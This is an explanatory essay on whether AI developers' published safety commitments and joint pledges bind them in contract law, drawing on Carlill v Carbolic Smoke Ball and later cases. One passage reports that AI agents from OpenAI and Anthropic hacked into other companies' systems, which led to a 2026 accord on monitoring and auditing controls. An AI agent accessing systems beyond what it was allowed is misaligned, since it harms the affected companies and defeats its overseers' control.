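# Whether a published AI safety commitment is legally binding, and whether a bond makes it serious

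## Published safety commitments and the law of promises

A safety commitment is a published statement by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) about what it will do for safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Since 2023 most leading developers have made such commitments, some on their own and some jointly with rivals at a government's invitation. Most are voluntary. A developer that breaks one risks embarrassment. Whether it also risks losing a lawsuit depends mainly on the law of promises, and the answer varies with the commitment's wording, what other people did in response, and which country's law applies.

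A common starting point is the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893). The Court of Appeal held a company to a reward it had offered in a newspaper advertisement, partly because the company had also advertised a £1000 bank deposit as proof of its sincerity. By analogy, an AI developer might make a safety commitment serious by putting money behind it, either as a deposit or as a bond. A deposit is money that the promisor says it has set aside, though others may have no right to it. A bond is an enforceable arrangement under which a fixed sum passes to someone else if the promisor breaks the commitment.

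### Frameworks and if-then rules

The most detailed commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable AI models say how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The idea came from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR proposed it in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

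Most frameworks rest on a conditional rule that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place first. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quoted is a fairly clear example. It classes a model's capability as "High" if the model can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The next level, "Critical", includes a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For a Critical model, OpenAI wants safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

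The duty in this rule falls due when the model reaches the threshold, an event lawyers would call the trigger. OpenAI ordinarily runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. An outsider who wanted to prove a breach would have to challenge those tests and judgments.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision, which is important to the question of whether a developer can simply change its mind. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that most such risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into legal duties. One is California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with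 it.

### The joint pledges

The companies have made three joint pledges in addition to their own frameworks. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Slaughter and May, *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

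Parts of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) are almost as detailed as a commercial specification. The watermarking clause covers tools for checking whether a company's system made a given piece of content. It specifies what the watermark should identify (the service or model, but not necessarily the user) and exempts material that nobody would mistake for real, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. But nobody involved presented the commitments as enforceable. The announcement, which Digital Watch reproduced in *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and a law firm's note in the National Law Review noted that no government action enforced them.

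The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in South Korea. The UK government, which secured them with the Korean government, counted sixteen signatories, including companies from China and the Middle East. These commitments contain the strongest clause in any of the three pledges. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2024), if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds at which they would be intolerable. However, each company was to define those thresholds itself.

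The Seoul companies also committed to publishing their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR could find twelve frameworks in December 2025, which is a middling record for twenty signatories. The Seoul text included no consequence for missing the deadline.

The third pledge dates from 29 September 2026. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, President Trump invited the heads of the industry to lunch at the White House. They came out with a document titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Others, including Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is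 Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

Six companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the people who did so: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed as well. The text takes up one page, or two with the page of signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

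- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes what they find

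The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. According to Mascellino, the text allows that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

The document specifies no consequences for a company that does not do these things. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive claims. He went further in a Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, calling the document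 "almost like a constitution". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) more accurately treated it as a voluntary path toward a self-regulation standard.

"Morally binding" has no settled legal meaning. If anything, the phrase would help a company argue that it isn't legally bound, because it suggests that the people at the signing had in mind a moral duty rather than a legal one. But it isn't conclusive, because it is only one signatory's description of the document, Trump's, and judges deciding whether a contract exists look mainly at what the parties wrote and did, as a reasonable person would have understood it.

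### The lost dog

Contract law has few parts, and an example from Lord Justice Bowen, one of the three judges in *Carlill*, shows nearly all of them. A man advertises that he will pay anybody who brings his lost dog to a particular place. Nobody expects the police, or others whose business is finding dogs, to write him a note accepting his proposal. They look for the dog, and when they find it they have done what he asked.

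Suppose the owner of a lost dog advertises a £50 reward for its return. The advertisement is an offer, meaning a proposal that binds the person who makes it once somebody accepts. It is an offer to the public because anyone can accept it by returning the dog, but the owner has a contract only with the person who does. Acceptance normally means telling the other side that you agree. Here the owner has shown that he only cares about getting the dog back and doesn't need to be told, so returning it counts as acceptance.

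The result is a unilateral contract, in which only one side makes a promise and the other accepts by doing the requested act. The searcher promised nothing and can stop looking at any time without owing the owner anything. In most business contracts, both sides make promises. When a hospital buys access to an AI model, for example, it promises to pay and the developer promises to supply the model, and each can sue the other for breach.

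English and American law usually also require consideration, which is whatever the person receiving the promise gives or suffers in return for it. The finder's trouble in returning the dog is enough. Courts check that the finder took that trouble in return for the promise, but not whether it was worth £50. If the owner had just announced that he would give £50 to the next person he met, that person would have no claim, because the owner asked for nothing in exchange. For the same reason, someone who returns the dog without having heard of the reward usually cannot claim it, because they were not responding to the offer.

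Under promissory estoppel, a court can sometimes enforce a promise because someone relied on it, even though nobody gave consideration for it. Suppose a developer announces that it will keep a certain safeguard on its model for two years, and a hospital, relying on this, scraps its own safety checks. If the safeguard is gone after a month, the hospital is worse off than if it had never believed the promise.

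All of this applies only if the developer has made a promise. Puffery, which is promotional talk too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to take as a promise or a fact, does not count. A developer's claim to be building "the safest AI in the world" would probably be puffery. A statement that it will not release a particular kind of model before completing a particular test is much harder to dismiss that way.

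OpenAI's rule on biological weapons looks like a promise, as the advertisement did, but it is harder to say what the reader is supposed to do in return. The dog's owner asked the public for one thing. A developer that publishes a framework does not obviously want anything from its readers, except perhaps their confidence, and it is not clear that being reassured counts as performing an act.

### Whose law applies

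*Carlill* binds lower courts in England but has no binding force in California, where at least five of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) have their headquarters. A dispute under English law would most likely involve Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A developer can usually decide in advance which law applies by including a governing-law clause. Without one, a court applies its own rules to find the law most closely connected to the promise. For a promise about how a developer runs its own laboratory, that will often be the law of the place where the developer is based. Consumers in other countries may keep some protection under their own country's law.

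English and California law agree about rewards for lost dogs. Under section 1584 of California's Civil Code, as in Bowen LJ's judgment, performing the conditions of a proposal counts as accepting it. They differ more on promises that nobody paid for. In England promissory estoppel is generally only a defence. It can stop a promisor from going back on a promise not to insist on its existing rights, but it does not give the disappointed person a claim. In California it can support a claim if the person suing shows a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a resulting loss, though the judge may limit the remedy to what fairness requires. The hospital that scrapped its safety checks in reliance on a published commitment would therefore have a better chance in California than in England.

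English law has a compensating advantage for a developer that wants to commit itself. It enforces a promise made in a deed, a document signed with certain formalities, even without consideration. California has abolished the special force of sealed documents, and a written instrument there only raises a presumption of consideration, which the promisor can try to rebut.

English and American courts might also treat "morally binding" differently. English courts require an intention to create legal relations, though they normally presume it in business dealings. The usual American rule does not require anyone to intend legal consequences, but a clear sign that the parties intended none can prevent a contract from forming. A company relying on Trump's phrase would have an argument under either system but could not be certain of winning.

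### The order of questions

A reader can assess a particular safety commitment by asking the following questions in order. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the contract claim usually fails.

1. Is there a promise? The text may contain a definite undertaking, or only a description of current practice, an aspiration or puffery.
2. Did anyone accept it? Somebody has to have done what the developer asked for, or at least have relied on the promise in a way the law protects.
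3. Can the developer withdraw it? The dog's owner can normally take down the notice before anyone has started looking, and every framework in METR's survey allows for changes.
4. What could a court order? Making someone pay £50 is easy. Making a company hold back a model, or run a test properly, is another matter.
5. Does other law apply? Statutes on AI frameworks and on misleading statements do not depend on anyone's having made a contract, so this question is worth asking even after a "no" higher up.
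6. Would a bond help? With a fixed sum at stake, a court might only have to decide whether the trigger had occurred and who should get the money. The sum would also have to be large enough for the developer to care about losing it.

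## What the £1000 deposit proved in Carlill

The carbolic smoke ball was a hollow rubber ball filled with carbolic acid powder. The user held its tube to a nostril and squeezed. Frederick Augustus Roe, an American inventor, patented it on 7 December 1889 as a cure and a preventive, while a deadly strain of influenza was spreading (Jackson 2009, *Inhalation Treatment for Asthma*).

On 13 November 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised its smoke ball in the Pall Mall Gazette and other newspapers. The full wording is in the law report of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*. The company offered a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza, a cold or any disease caused by taking cold after using the ball three times a day for two weeks according to the printed directions. It added that £1000 was on deposit with the Alliance Bank in Regent Street,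 "shewing our sincerity in the matter". It also said that it had sold many thousand balls during the last influenza epidemic and knew of no user who had caught the disease.

A ball cost 10 shillings, or half a pound, so the company had to sell 200 of them to cover one reward. The £1000 deposit would have paid for ten rewards.

Louisa Carlill saw the advertisement, bought a smoke ball from a chemist and used it three times a day from 20 November 1891 until she caught influenza on 17 January 1892. She had used it for more than eight weeks, though the company had asked for only two. When she claimed the reward, the company refused to pay, and she sued.

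Mr Justice Hawkins gave judgment for Mrs Carlill in July 1892, and all three judges of the Court of Appeal (Lindley, Bowen and A. L. Smith) dismissed the company's appeal on 7 December. The case is usually dated 1893, the year of the printed report. English courts still follow the decision. ICLR, which publishes England's main series of law reports, lists a Court of Appeal case that applied it in 2016.

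### The company's defences

At trial, the company argued that the arrangement was either a bet or an invalid insurance policy. Hawkins J rejected the first argument because either side can win or lose a bet. Once Mrs Carlill had used the ball for a fortnight, she could not lose anything under the contract and the company could not win anything. The insurance argument failed because the statute applied only to written policies, and this contract arose from Mrs Carlill's conduct. The Court of Appeal told her barristers that they need not argue either point.

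The company argued that its advertisement was puffery that merely expressed its confidence in the smoke ball. All three appeal judges rejected this defence and referred to the deposit in doing so.

Vagueness was a more difficult objection. The company had set no time limit, so its barrister, Finlay, argued that somebody could use the ball for a fortnight, catch influenza ten years later and demand £100. The judges considered three limits. The reward might cover people who fell ill during the epidemic, while still using the ball, or within a reasonable time after using it. Lindley LJ preferred the reasonable time, and thought that a chemist and a physician could help a court work out how long that was. Bowen LJ preferred the period of use. A. L. Smith LJ did not choose, because Mrs Carlill won under any of the three.

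*Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1892), an article in the Solicitors Journal, saw "an element of danger" for Mrs Carlill in the objection that the contract was too vague, but concluded that a contract is not vague just because people disagree about what it means. The same reasoning would help someone suing an AI developer over a loosely worded capability threshold if the model had crossed it on every reasonable reading. It would help much less if the model had done so on only some of them.

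The company also argued that it could not have contracted with the whole world. Bowen LJ replied that it had contracted only with the people who came forward and met the conditions "on the faith of the advertisement". He distinguished the company's offer from advertisements of books for sale or houses to let, which only invite people to negotiate.

The company had relied on *Gerhard v Bates* (1853), in which a promoter promised large dividends to people who bought shares in his company. The plaintiff had bought his shares from somebody else and lost his contract claim because he had not shown that the promise extended to him. Mrs Carlill had bought her ball from a chemist, not from the company, but the company had promised the reward to "any person" who used one.

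Finlay argued for the company that it could not have known Mrs Carlill had accepted its offer. He compared using a smoke ball at home to writing a letter and keeping it in a drawer. Bowen LJ replied that the rule requiring notice exists for the benefit of the person making the offer, who can waive it. He gave the example of a reward for finding a lost dog, which nobody is expected to accept in writing before searching. Lindley LJ doubted that Mrs Carlill had to give notice at all. If she did, he thought it was enough to tell the company once she had met the conditions, since it had not withdrawn the offer by then.

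The company complained that, in practice, it could not check whether claimants had really used the ball. A. L. Smith LJ found nothing in the advertisement about supervising customers and refused to read in such a requirement. Bowen LJ said that people who make extravagant promises probably do so because it pays them, and that extravagance is no legal excuse.

The remaining defence was that Mrs Carlill had given no consideration. Finlay argued that the company wanted people to buy smoke balls and gained nothing when they used them, and that on the company's wording even a thief could claim. The judges found consideration both in the inconvenience Mrs Carlill had gone to at the company's request and in the company's indirect benefit, since people confident enough to use the balls would help to sell more of them. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* adds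 the purchase price as a third kind, but she had paid that to the chemist, and the judges based their reasoning on her use of the ball.

On Hawkins J's analysis, the contract came into existence when Mrs Carlill completed the fortnight of using the smoke ball, in early December 1891. Catching influenza more than six weeks later made the £100 payable, but it was not part of what she gave in return for the promise. Finlay had stressed that she could not earn the reward by her own efforts, because she also had to fall ill. On Hawkins J's approach, a promise can bind before anyone knows whether the promisor will ever have to perform it. That is normally unknown when a developer promises what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

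The judges used the deposit to answer only one of the company's five main defences, that the promise was mere puffery. Mrs Carlill answered the others with the wording of the promise and what she had done in response to it.

### What each judge made of the money

Lindley LJ relied most heavily on the deposit. He asked whether the advertisement was "a mere puff which meant nothing", answered no, and based his answer on the sentence about the £1000. But he also insisted that he was not inferring a promise, because the promise was already there, "as plain as words can make it".

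Lindley LJ thought the promise was plain, but he still relied on the deposit because he had to decide whether the company was serious as well as what it had said. The words of the advertisement settled what the company was promising, and the deposit helped to show that it was serious. Clear words don't always show that. Someone who announces "I'll give you a million pounds if that bus comes on time" has used clear words of promise, but nobody expects to be paid.

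Bowen LJ read more into the deposit. To show that the company intended to pay, he said that according to the advertisement the £1000 was at the bank "for the purpose". The company had written only that the deposit showed its sincerity. His reading is an inference, though a natural one, since it is hard to see how the money could show sincerity about paying rewards unless it was there to pay them.

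A. L. Smith LJ went further and called the money "security for what is being offered", as well as proof of sincerity. Strictly, security is a right over particular property that a creditor can use if the debtor fails to pay, such as a mortgage lender's right over a house. The company had given its readers no such right. He was probably using the word loosely, to describe what readers would have thought the money was for.

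Hawkins J had kept closest to the advertisement's wording. In *Carlill v. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* in the Queen's Bench, he said the company could only have announced the deposit to make readers believe it was serious. He suspected that very few sensible readers believed it. But he said such advertisements appeal more to the "credulous and weak", and a seller who makes public promises to sell more "must not be surprised if occasionally he is held to his promise".

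None of the four judges asked whether the £1000 existed. The parties agreed on the facts, and the law reports contain no evidence from the bank. Whether the money was there hardly mattered for Mrs Carlill's claim, because a reasonable reader had only the company's announcement to go on. Lindley LJ allowed for the deposit having been made or only announced when he asked why the company had deposited the money "or that statement made". If the account had been empty, the company would still have owed her £100, and it might also have been liable for fraud.

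The deposit was a very poor guide to what the company would do. The company had advertised its sincerity, but when a customer met its conditions, it refused to pay and argued through two courts that it had never meant to be bound. A deposit that can be withdrawn at any time costs the depositor only the use of the money in the meantime, and announcing a deposit without making it costs even less.

The deposit could not supply consideration either. A company that moves its own money into a bank has received nothing from its customers.

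Mrs Carlill also acquired no right to the £1000. Hawkins J gave her judgment against the company for £100 and costs, which she could have enforced against any of the company's assets. Nothing in the advertisement stopped the company from emptying the account the next morning. Had it gone bankrupt, she would probably have had to claim alongside its other creditors. Her lawyers might have relied on a phrase like Bowen LJ's "for the purpose" to argue that the company held the money in trust for successful claimants. They had no need to, and a statement that money shows sincerity is weak evidence of a trust. The terms of a bond meant to pay somebody would have to specify who holds the money and who can claim it.

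The £1000 did not limit what the company might owe, either. An eleventh successful claimant would have had as good a case as the first ten. Lindley LJ said that if the company had exposed itself to a great many actions, it was "so much the worse for them".

### A promise "in honour"

Near the end of his argument, Finlay changed his approach and said the advertisement was "a promise in honour", which the company would have kept if someone had approached it properly.

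A. L. Smith LJ repeated the phrase and added "whatever that may mean". He could understand it only as a promise without consideration (a *nudum pactum*, or bare agreement). Mrs Carlill had given consideration, so the phrase did not help the company.

Trump similarly called the 2026 Joint Commitment "morally binding". On A. L. Smith LJ's approach, that description would not stop the document from being legally binding if it met the usual tests for a contract.

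A modern court would probably consider the point more carefully. English judges have since accepted that a business agreement can bind in honour only, as the House of Lords did in *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925). But in that case the parties had written this into their agreement. Finlay, a barrister, brought up honour after the dispute had begun, and no reader of the Pall Mall Gazette could have known about it. Trump's remark is better evidence than Finlay's argument because he made it to reporters on the day he signed, but weaker than a written term because it was not part of the document.

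Other remarks from that day would help the companies more. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump still had to name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Dario Amodei, who had just signed for Anthropic, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". The smoke ball company had been much more specific. It had stated the sum, the dose, the number of weeks and even the street where the bank was. A judge would probably care more about this difference in detail than about the word "morally".

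### If there had been no deposit

Mrs Carlill might well have won even if the company had never mentioned the £1000. English courts had been enforcing advertised rewards for decades, and the judges in *Carlill* placed her claim in that tradition. The earliest case they cited was *Williams v Carwardine* (1833), in which Carwardine had offered £20 for information about his brother's murder. Mary Anne Williams told the police what she knew only after her husband, one of the murderers, beat her so badly that she feared for her life. The court awarded her the £20 even though she had spoken up to clear her conscience rather than for the money. The University of Minnesota Law Library's account of the case mentions no deposit.

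The company's promise was also unusually exact. Anne Street, a law lecturer, says in the University of London's *A Classic Case Reviewed (Contract Law)* that students often attribute the result to the £1000 deposit. She calls this "too simplistic" and puts more weight on how clear the promise's wording was.

But a murder reward is not much like a medicine advertisement. Nobody doubts that a man whose brother has been murdered wants to know who did it. A medicine seller who offers £100 if the cure fails may just be boasting that it never fails, and the smoke ball company made that boast in its next paragraph. Victorian readers had reason to be wary of such claims. Street mentions a tablet that was supposed to prevent divorce. The sentence about the bank deposit gave readers a reason to treat this advertisement differently. It was also the only reason Lindley LJ gave for rejecting the puffery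 defence, and the Solicitors Journal reported the decision in the same way at the time.

Without the deposit, Mrs Carlill would probably still have won, but less comfortably. The advertisement specified a dosage, which mere boasts do not usually do, and Bowen LJ's remark about extravagant promises applies whether or not money has been deposited. But a judge inclined to see the advertisement as a puff could have cited the missing time limit as a further sign that the company was not serious, a view that the deposit made hard to hold.

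The deposit would have helped Mrs Carlill far less if the company had not also made a promise. Suppose it had announced only that it had every confidence in the smoke ball, that it aimed to treat disappointed customers fairly, and that it had deposited £1000 at the Alliance Bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill would have had nothing to sue for. Similarly, if an AI developer set aside $1 billion to show that it was serious about "responsible development", people might believe that it was sincere, but they still wouldn't know what it had promised to do.

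After losing, Roe formed a new company, this time with limited liability, according to *mrs carlill and carbolic smoke ball co* (2009), a post on a history blog. Limited liability normally meant that shareholders would not have to pay the company's debts themselves. He then advertised that only three people had ever claimed the £100, as proof that the ball worked. Three £100 rewards would have used up less than a third of the £1000. He doubled the reward but added small print that made it very difficult to claim. The Solicitors Journal had predicted that advertisers would be more cautious after *Carlill*, and Roe's drafting, at least, was more cautious. A developer that lost a case over its safety framework could respond in the same way, with a bigger headline promise and more conditions.

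## Reading the text for a promise

The smoke ball company put nearly everything Mrs Carlill needed into one sentence of an advertisement. A frontier safety framework can run to twenty pages, and many of its sentences promise nothing. Anyone who wants to know whether it binds the developer has to read it a sentence at a time and sort the sentences into four kinds:

- A firm promise is an undertaking to do, or not to do, some particular thing.
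- A statement of present policy reports what the developer does or intends now, without undertaking to carry on.
- A stated goal is something the developer says it will try to achieve.
- Puffery, the smoke ball company's main defence, is mere promotional talk.

Only a promise can become a contract. The other kinds may still matter under consumer and securities law, where puffery is a defence too. Four tests do most of the sorting:

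1. **A definite act.** What would the developer have to do, or stop doing? If nobody can describe conduct that would break the commitment, it is probably puffery.
2. **A date or trigger.** When does the duty fall due? Without an answer, the developer can always say "not yet".
3. **An outside check.** Could somebody outside the company find out whether it had complied? A secret breach is still a breach, but readers are less likely to take a sentence as an offer if they could never tell whether the developer had kept it.
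4. **Words that disclaim or reserve judgment.** "We aim to" signals a goal, and "our policy is" usually signals a present policy. "If we determine that" can leave a promise standing while letting the developer decide when it applies.

Judges ask how a reasonable person would have understood the words. These features have often decided the answer, including in disputes about a fighter jet, a bank loan and a school skiing trip, although judges don't work through them as a list.

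### The fighter jet

In the mid-1990s PepsiCo ran a promotion in which customers could exchange points from Pepsi packaging for merchandise. Its television commercial showed a teenager in a Pepsi T-shirt (75 points), a leather jacket (1,450) and sunglasses (175). He then landed a Harrier jet outside his school, and a caption listed it at 7,000,000 points.

John Leonard decided he couldn't drink enough Pepsi to get the jet, but the rules let customers buy points for ten cents each. He raised the money and sent in an order form, fifteen original points and a cheque for $700,008.50. PepsiCo's agents returned the cheque with an apology and some coupons for free drinks.

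Leonard sued for the jet, and in *Leonard v PepsiCo* (1999) Judge Kimba Wood of the federal court in New York ruled for PepsiCo without a trial (opinion reprinted in Mark, *Contracts Class Simulation*, 2024). The appeal court affirmed her decision for substantially the reasons she had given (ruling on FindLaw).

One of those reasons was that the commercial was obviously a joke. Judge Wood pointed out that a Harrier cost about $23 million, so a price of $700,000 was too good to be true. She applied an objective test, under which it didn't matter whether Leonard sincerely believed in the offer. She also refused to let him seek evidence of what PepsiCo had privately thought of the commercial. The same test could help someone suing an AI developer, because a published promise would not become puffery just because the company's executives had never taken their framework seriously.

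Her other main reason would be more useful to a developer. American courts generally treat an advertisement as an invitation to deal, not as an offer. They make an exception when the advertisement is clear and definite and leaves nothing to negotiate, as in *Lefkowitz v Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), where a shop had advertised a fur stole for $1, first come, first served. PepsiCo's commercial left the details to a catalogue, and the jet was not among the 53 items on its order form.

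A commentary from Oxford University Press also emphasises the catalogue, and says the court treated it as the offer. According to the summary at the head of the law report, however, the customer made the offer by sending in an order, which PepsiCo was free to refuse. Leonard loses on either account, because the jet was not in the catalogue and PepsiCo never accepted his order.

Judge Wood distinguished *Carlill* in the same way. The smoke ball company had told readers exactly what to do to earn £100, and a reader who did it needed no further agreement. PepsiCo had told viewers to collect points and consult the catalogue. It had not said that anybody who came to its headquarters with seven million points would get a jet, so any contract would have to come later.

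Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table with a column for the company's own plans. One entry reads "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which are safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Anthropic says in a footnote that the column summarises commitments from elsewhere and should not be read as adding to them. So although the entry sounds like a promise, someone who wanted to rely on it would first have to find a matching commitment in the rest of the policy or its accompanying documents.

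### "It is our policy"

The leading English case on statements of policy is *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989). The mining company had set up a subsidiary to trade on the London Metal Exchange. Kleinwort Benson, a bank, was willing to lend to the subsidiary and asked the parent for a guarantee. The parent refused and instead gave the bank a letter of comfort, which reassures a lender about a subsidiary's debts without guaranteeing them.

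The parent wrote that it was "our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. In 1985 the tin market collapsed and the subsidiary failed. The parent declined to pay the subsidiary's debts.

Mr Justice Hirst found for the bank in *Kleinwort Benson* in 1988, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson read the sentence as a statement of the parent's policy on the day it wrote the letter. Nobody had shown that the statement was false at the time, and the parent had not promised to keep the policy. In the same letter, the parent had said that it would not reduce its financial interest in the subsidiary until the loans were repaid, so it evidently knew how to word a promise about the future.

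On this reasoning, "It is our policy to test every model before release" and "We will test every model before release" are different commitments, though most readers would hardly notice the difference. A developer that wrote only the first could change its policy and release an untested model the next day.

Other courts have been less strict. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991) describes the controversy over the decision and compares the English cases with Australian ones and with the civil-law solution. In *Banque Brussels Lambert v Australian National Industries* (1989), a judge in New South Wales held a parent company to a letter about its "practice" of ensuring that a company in its group could pay its debts. He was reluctant to treat a serious commercial document as having no legal force.

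American employment law gives even less protection to a company that uses the word "policy". In *Woolley v Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employer could be bound by the dismissal policy in its staff manual unless the manual included a clear and prominent disclaimer. Employees had kept working after receiving the manual, which gave the court a reason to enforce it that most readers of an AI framework could not offer. Still, a Californian developer should not assume that calling a commitment a policy prevents it from being binding.

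The bargaining history also matters. Kleinwort Benson had asked for a guarantee, failed to get one, and told the parent it would probably charge more for the loan as a result. It knew it was getting something weaker. Members of the public who read a safety framework have no such history with the developer, so *Kleinwort Benson* is a less reliable guide to how a court would read the same words addressed to them.

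### The notice at the travel agent's

In *Bowerman v Association of British Travel Agents* (decided in 1995, usually cited by its 1996 report), the Court of Appeal had to interpret a notice that members of the association (ABTA) displayed to the public. The notice described how ABTA protected customers if a member went out of business. For holidays that had not yet begun, it said that ABTA "arranges for you to be reimbursed" the money paid.

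A tour operator failed before a school party could go on its skiing trip. ABTA refunded the cost of the holiday but not the insurance premiums. The pupils had a claim to the premiums only if the notice had created a contract between them and ABTA.

Waite and Hobhouse LJJ held that it had. An ordinary customer would have understood the notice as a promise, and could accept it by booking with a member of ABTA. The sentence specified what ABTA would do for the customer and when, although it never used the word "promise" and its verb was in the present tense, as in the comfort letter. A customer with a receipt could work out how much was due. ABTA also had an obvious reason to want people to rely on the sentence, since the protection encouraged them to book with its members. The majority found a promise in this sentence even though other parts of the notice only gave information or described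 what ABTA would try to do.

Hirst LJ dissented. He thought the notice described a scheme ABTA ran for its members' customers and did not offer those customers a contract. The Court of Appeal had earlier reversed him in *Kleinwort Benson*, where he had found a promise in the comfort letter. An experienced commercial judge can evidently err in either direction, which is a good reason not to be too confident about borderline sentences in AI frameworks.

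### Sorting real clauses

Many clauses in AI frameworks are promises that let the developer decide when they apply or what satisfies them. The table below calls these "weak promises". If a company keeps complete freedom to do as it likes, courts usually say that it has promised nothing. If it only keeps the right to judge some fact, such as whether a model is dangerous, the clause can still count as a promise. A court may then require the company to judge honestly and, in England, rationally, as the Supreme Court held in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). This does constrain the developer, but one with plausible test results would probably meet the requirement.

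The Anthropic clauses come from version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed three later versions, ending with version 3.3 of 26 May. The only change in its summaries that bears on these clauses is in version 3.3, which refined the rules for updates between regular Risk Reports, Anthropic's published assessments of the dangers its models pose.

The OpenAI clauses come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind clauses from its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, which the company has since revised. An agency report carried by Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives one of the fuller accounts of the wording of the Joint Commitment of September 2026.

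| Clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Firm promise | The act and the deadline are clear, and anyone can look for the report online |
| Anthropic will not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns | Firm promise | It rules out a particular kind of contract term, and staff can read their own contracts |
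| Anthropic will publish a discussion of certain internal models within 30 days of deciding that its reporting rules cover them | Weak promise | The deadline is exact, but it runs from a decision that outsiders may not know about |
| Anthropic intends its Risk Reports to be direct and candid | Present policy | It reports an intention, as the comfort letter did |
| Anthropic sets safety goals in a published roadmap | Stated goal | Anthropic says that they are "not hard commitments" |
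| Anthropic says "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce AI risks | Puffery | It is a loose prediction, with no agreed way to measure who is leading |
| OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risk | Weak promise | The act is definite, but OpenAI judges both the capability and the safeguards |
| OpenAI will halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Weak promise | OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the level, and outsiders cannot see whether work has stopped |
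| OpenAI will release information about its test results for major deployments | Firm promise | Readers can see whether it has published anything, though it chooses how much detail to give |
| Google DeepMind puts a model that has reached a critical capability level on general release only after a governance body has approved the safety case | Present policy, arguably a promise | It describes a procedure in the present tense, and *Kleinwort Benson* and *Bowerman* point in different directions |
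| Google DeepMind's response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold | Present policy | "May" describes an option, not a duty |
| Google DeepMind aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks to public safety | Stated goal | It undertakes to try, and decides for itself which risks qualify |
| The Joint Commitment's signatories are "committed" to four layers of controls and audits | Weak promise | The layers are fairly specific, but there is no starting date and no standard for an adequate control |
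| The signatories will meet regularly to develop safety standards | Weak promise | Two meetings a decade might count as regular, and nobody has to agree to anything at them |
| The signatories believe that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely | Puffery | It states a belief and requires no particular act |

Anthropic's policy contains all four kinds of sentence, so, as with the comfort letter, the question is which sentences are promises, not whether the whole document is one. Sentences of different kinds can also be close together. Anthropic firmly promises to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publish a redacted version, but the goals in the roadmap are not firm promises. Anthropic would break its word if it took the roadmap down, but not if it missed every goal and said so.

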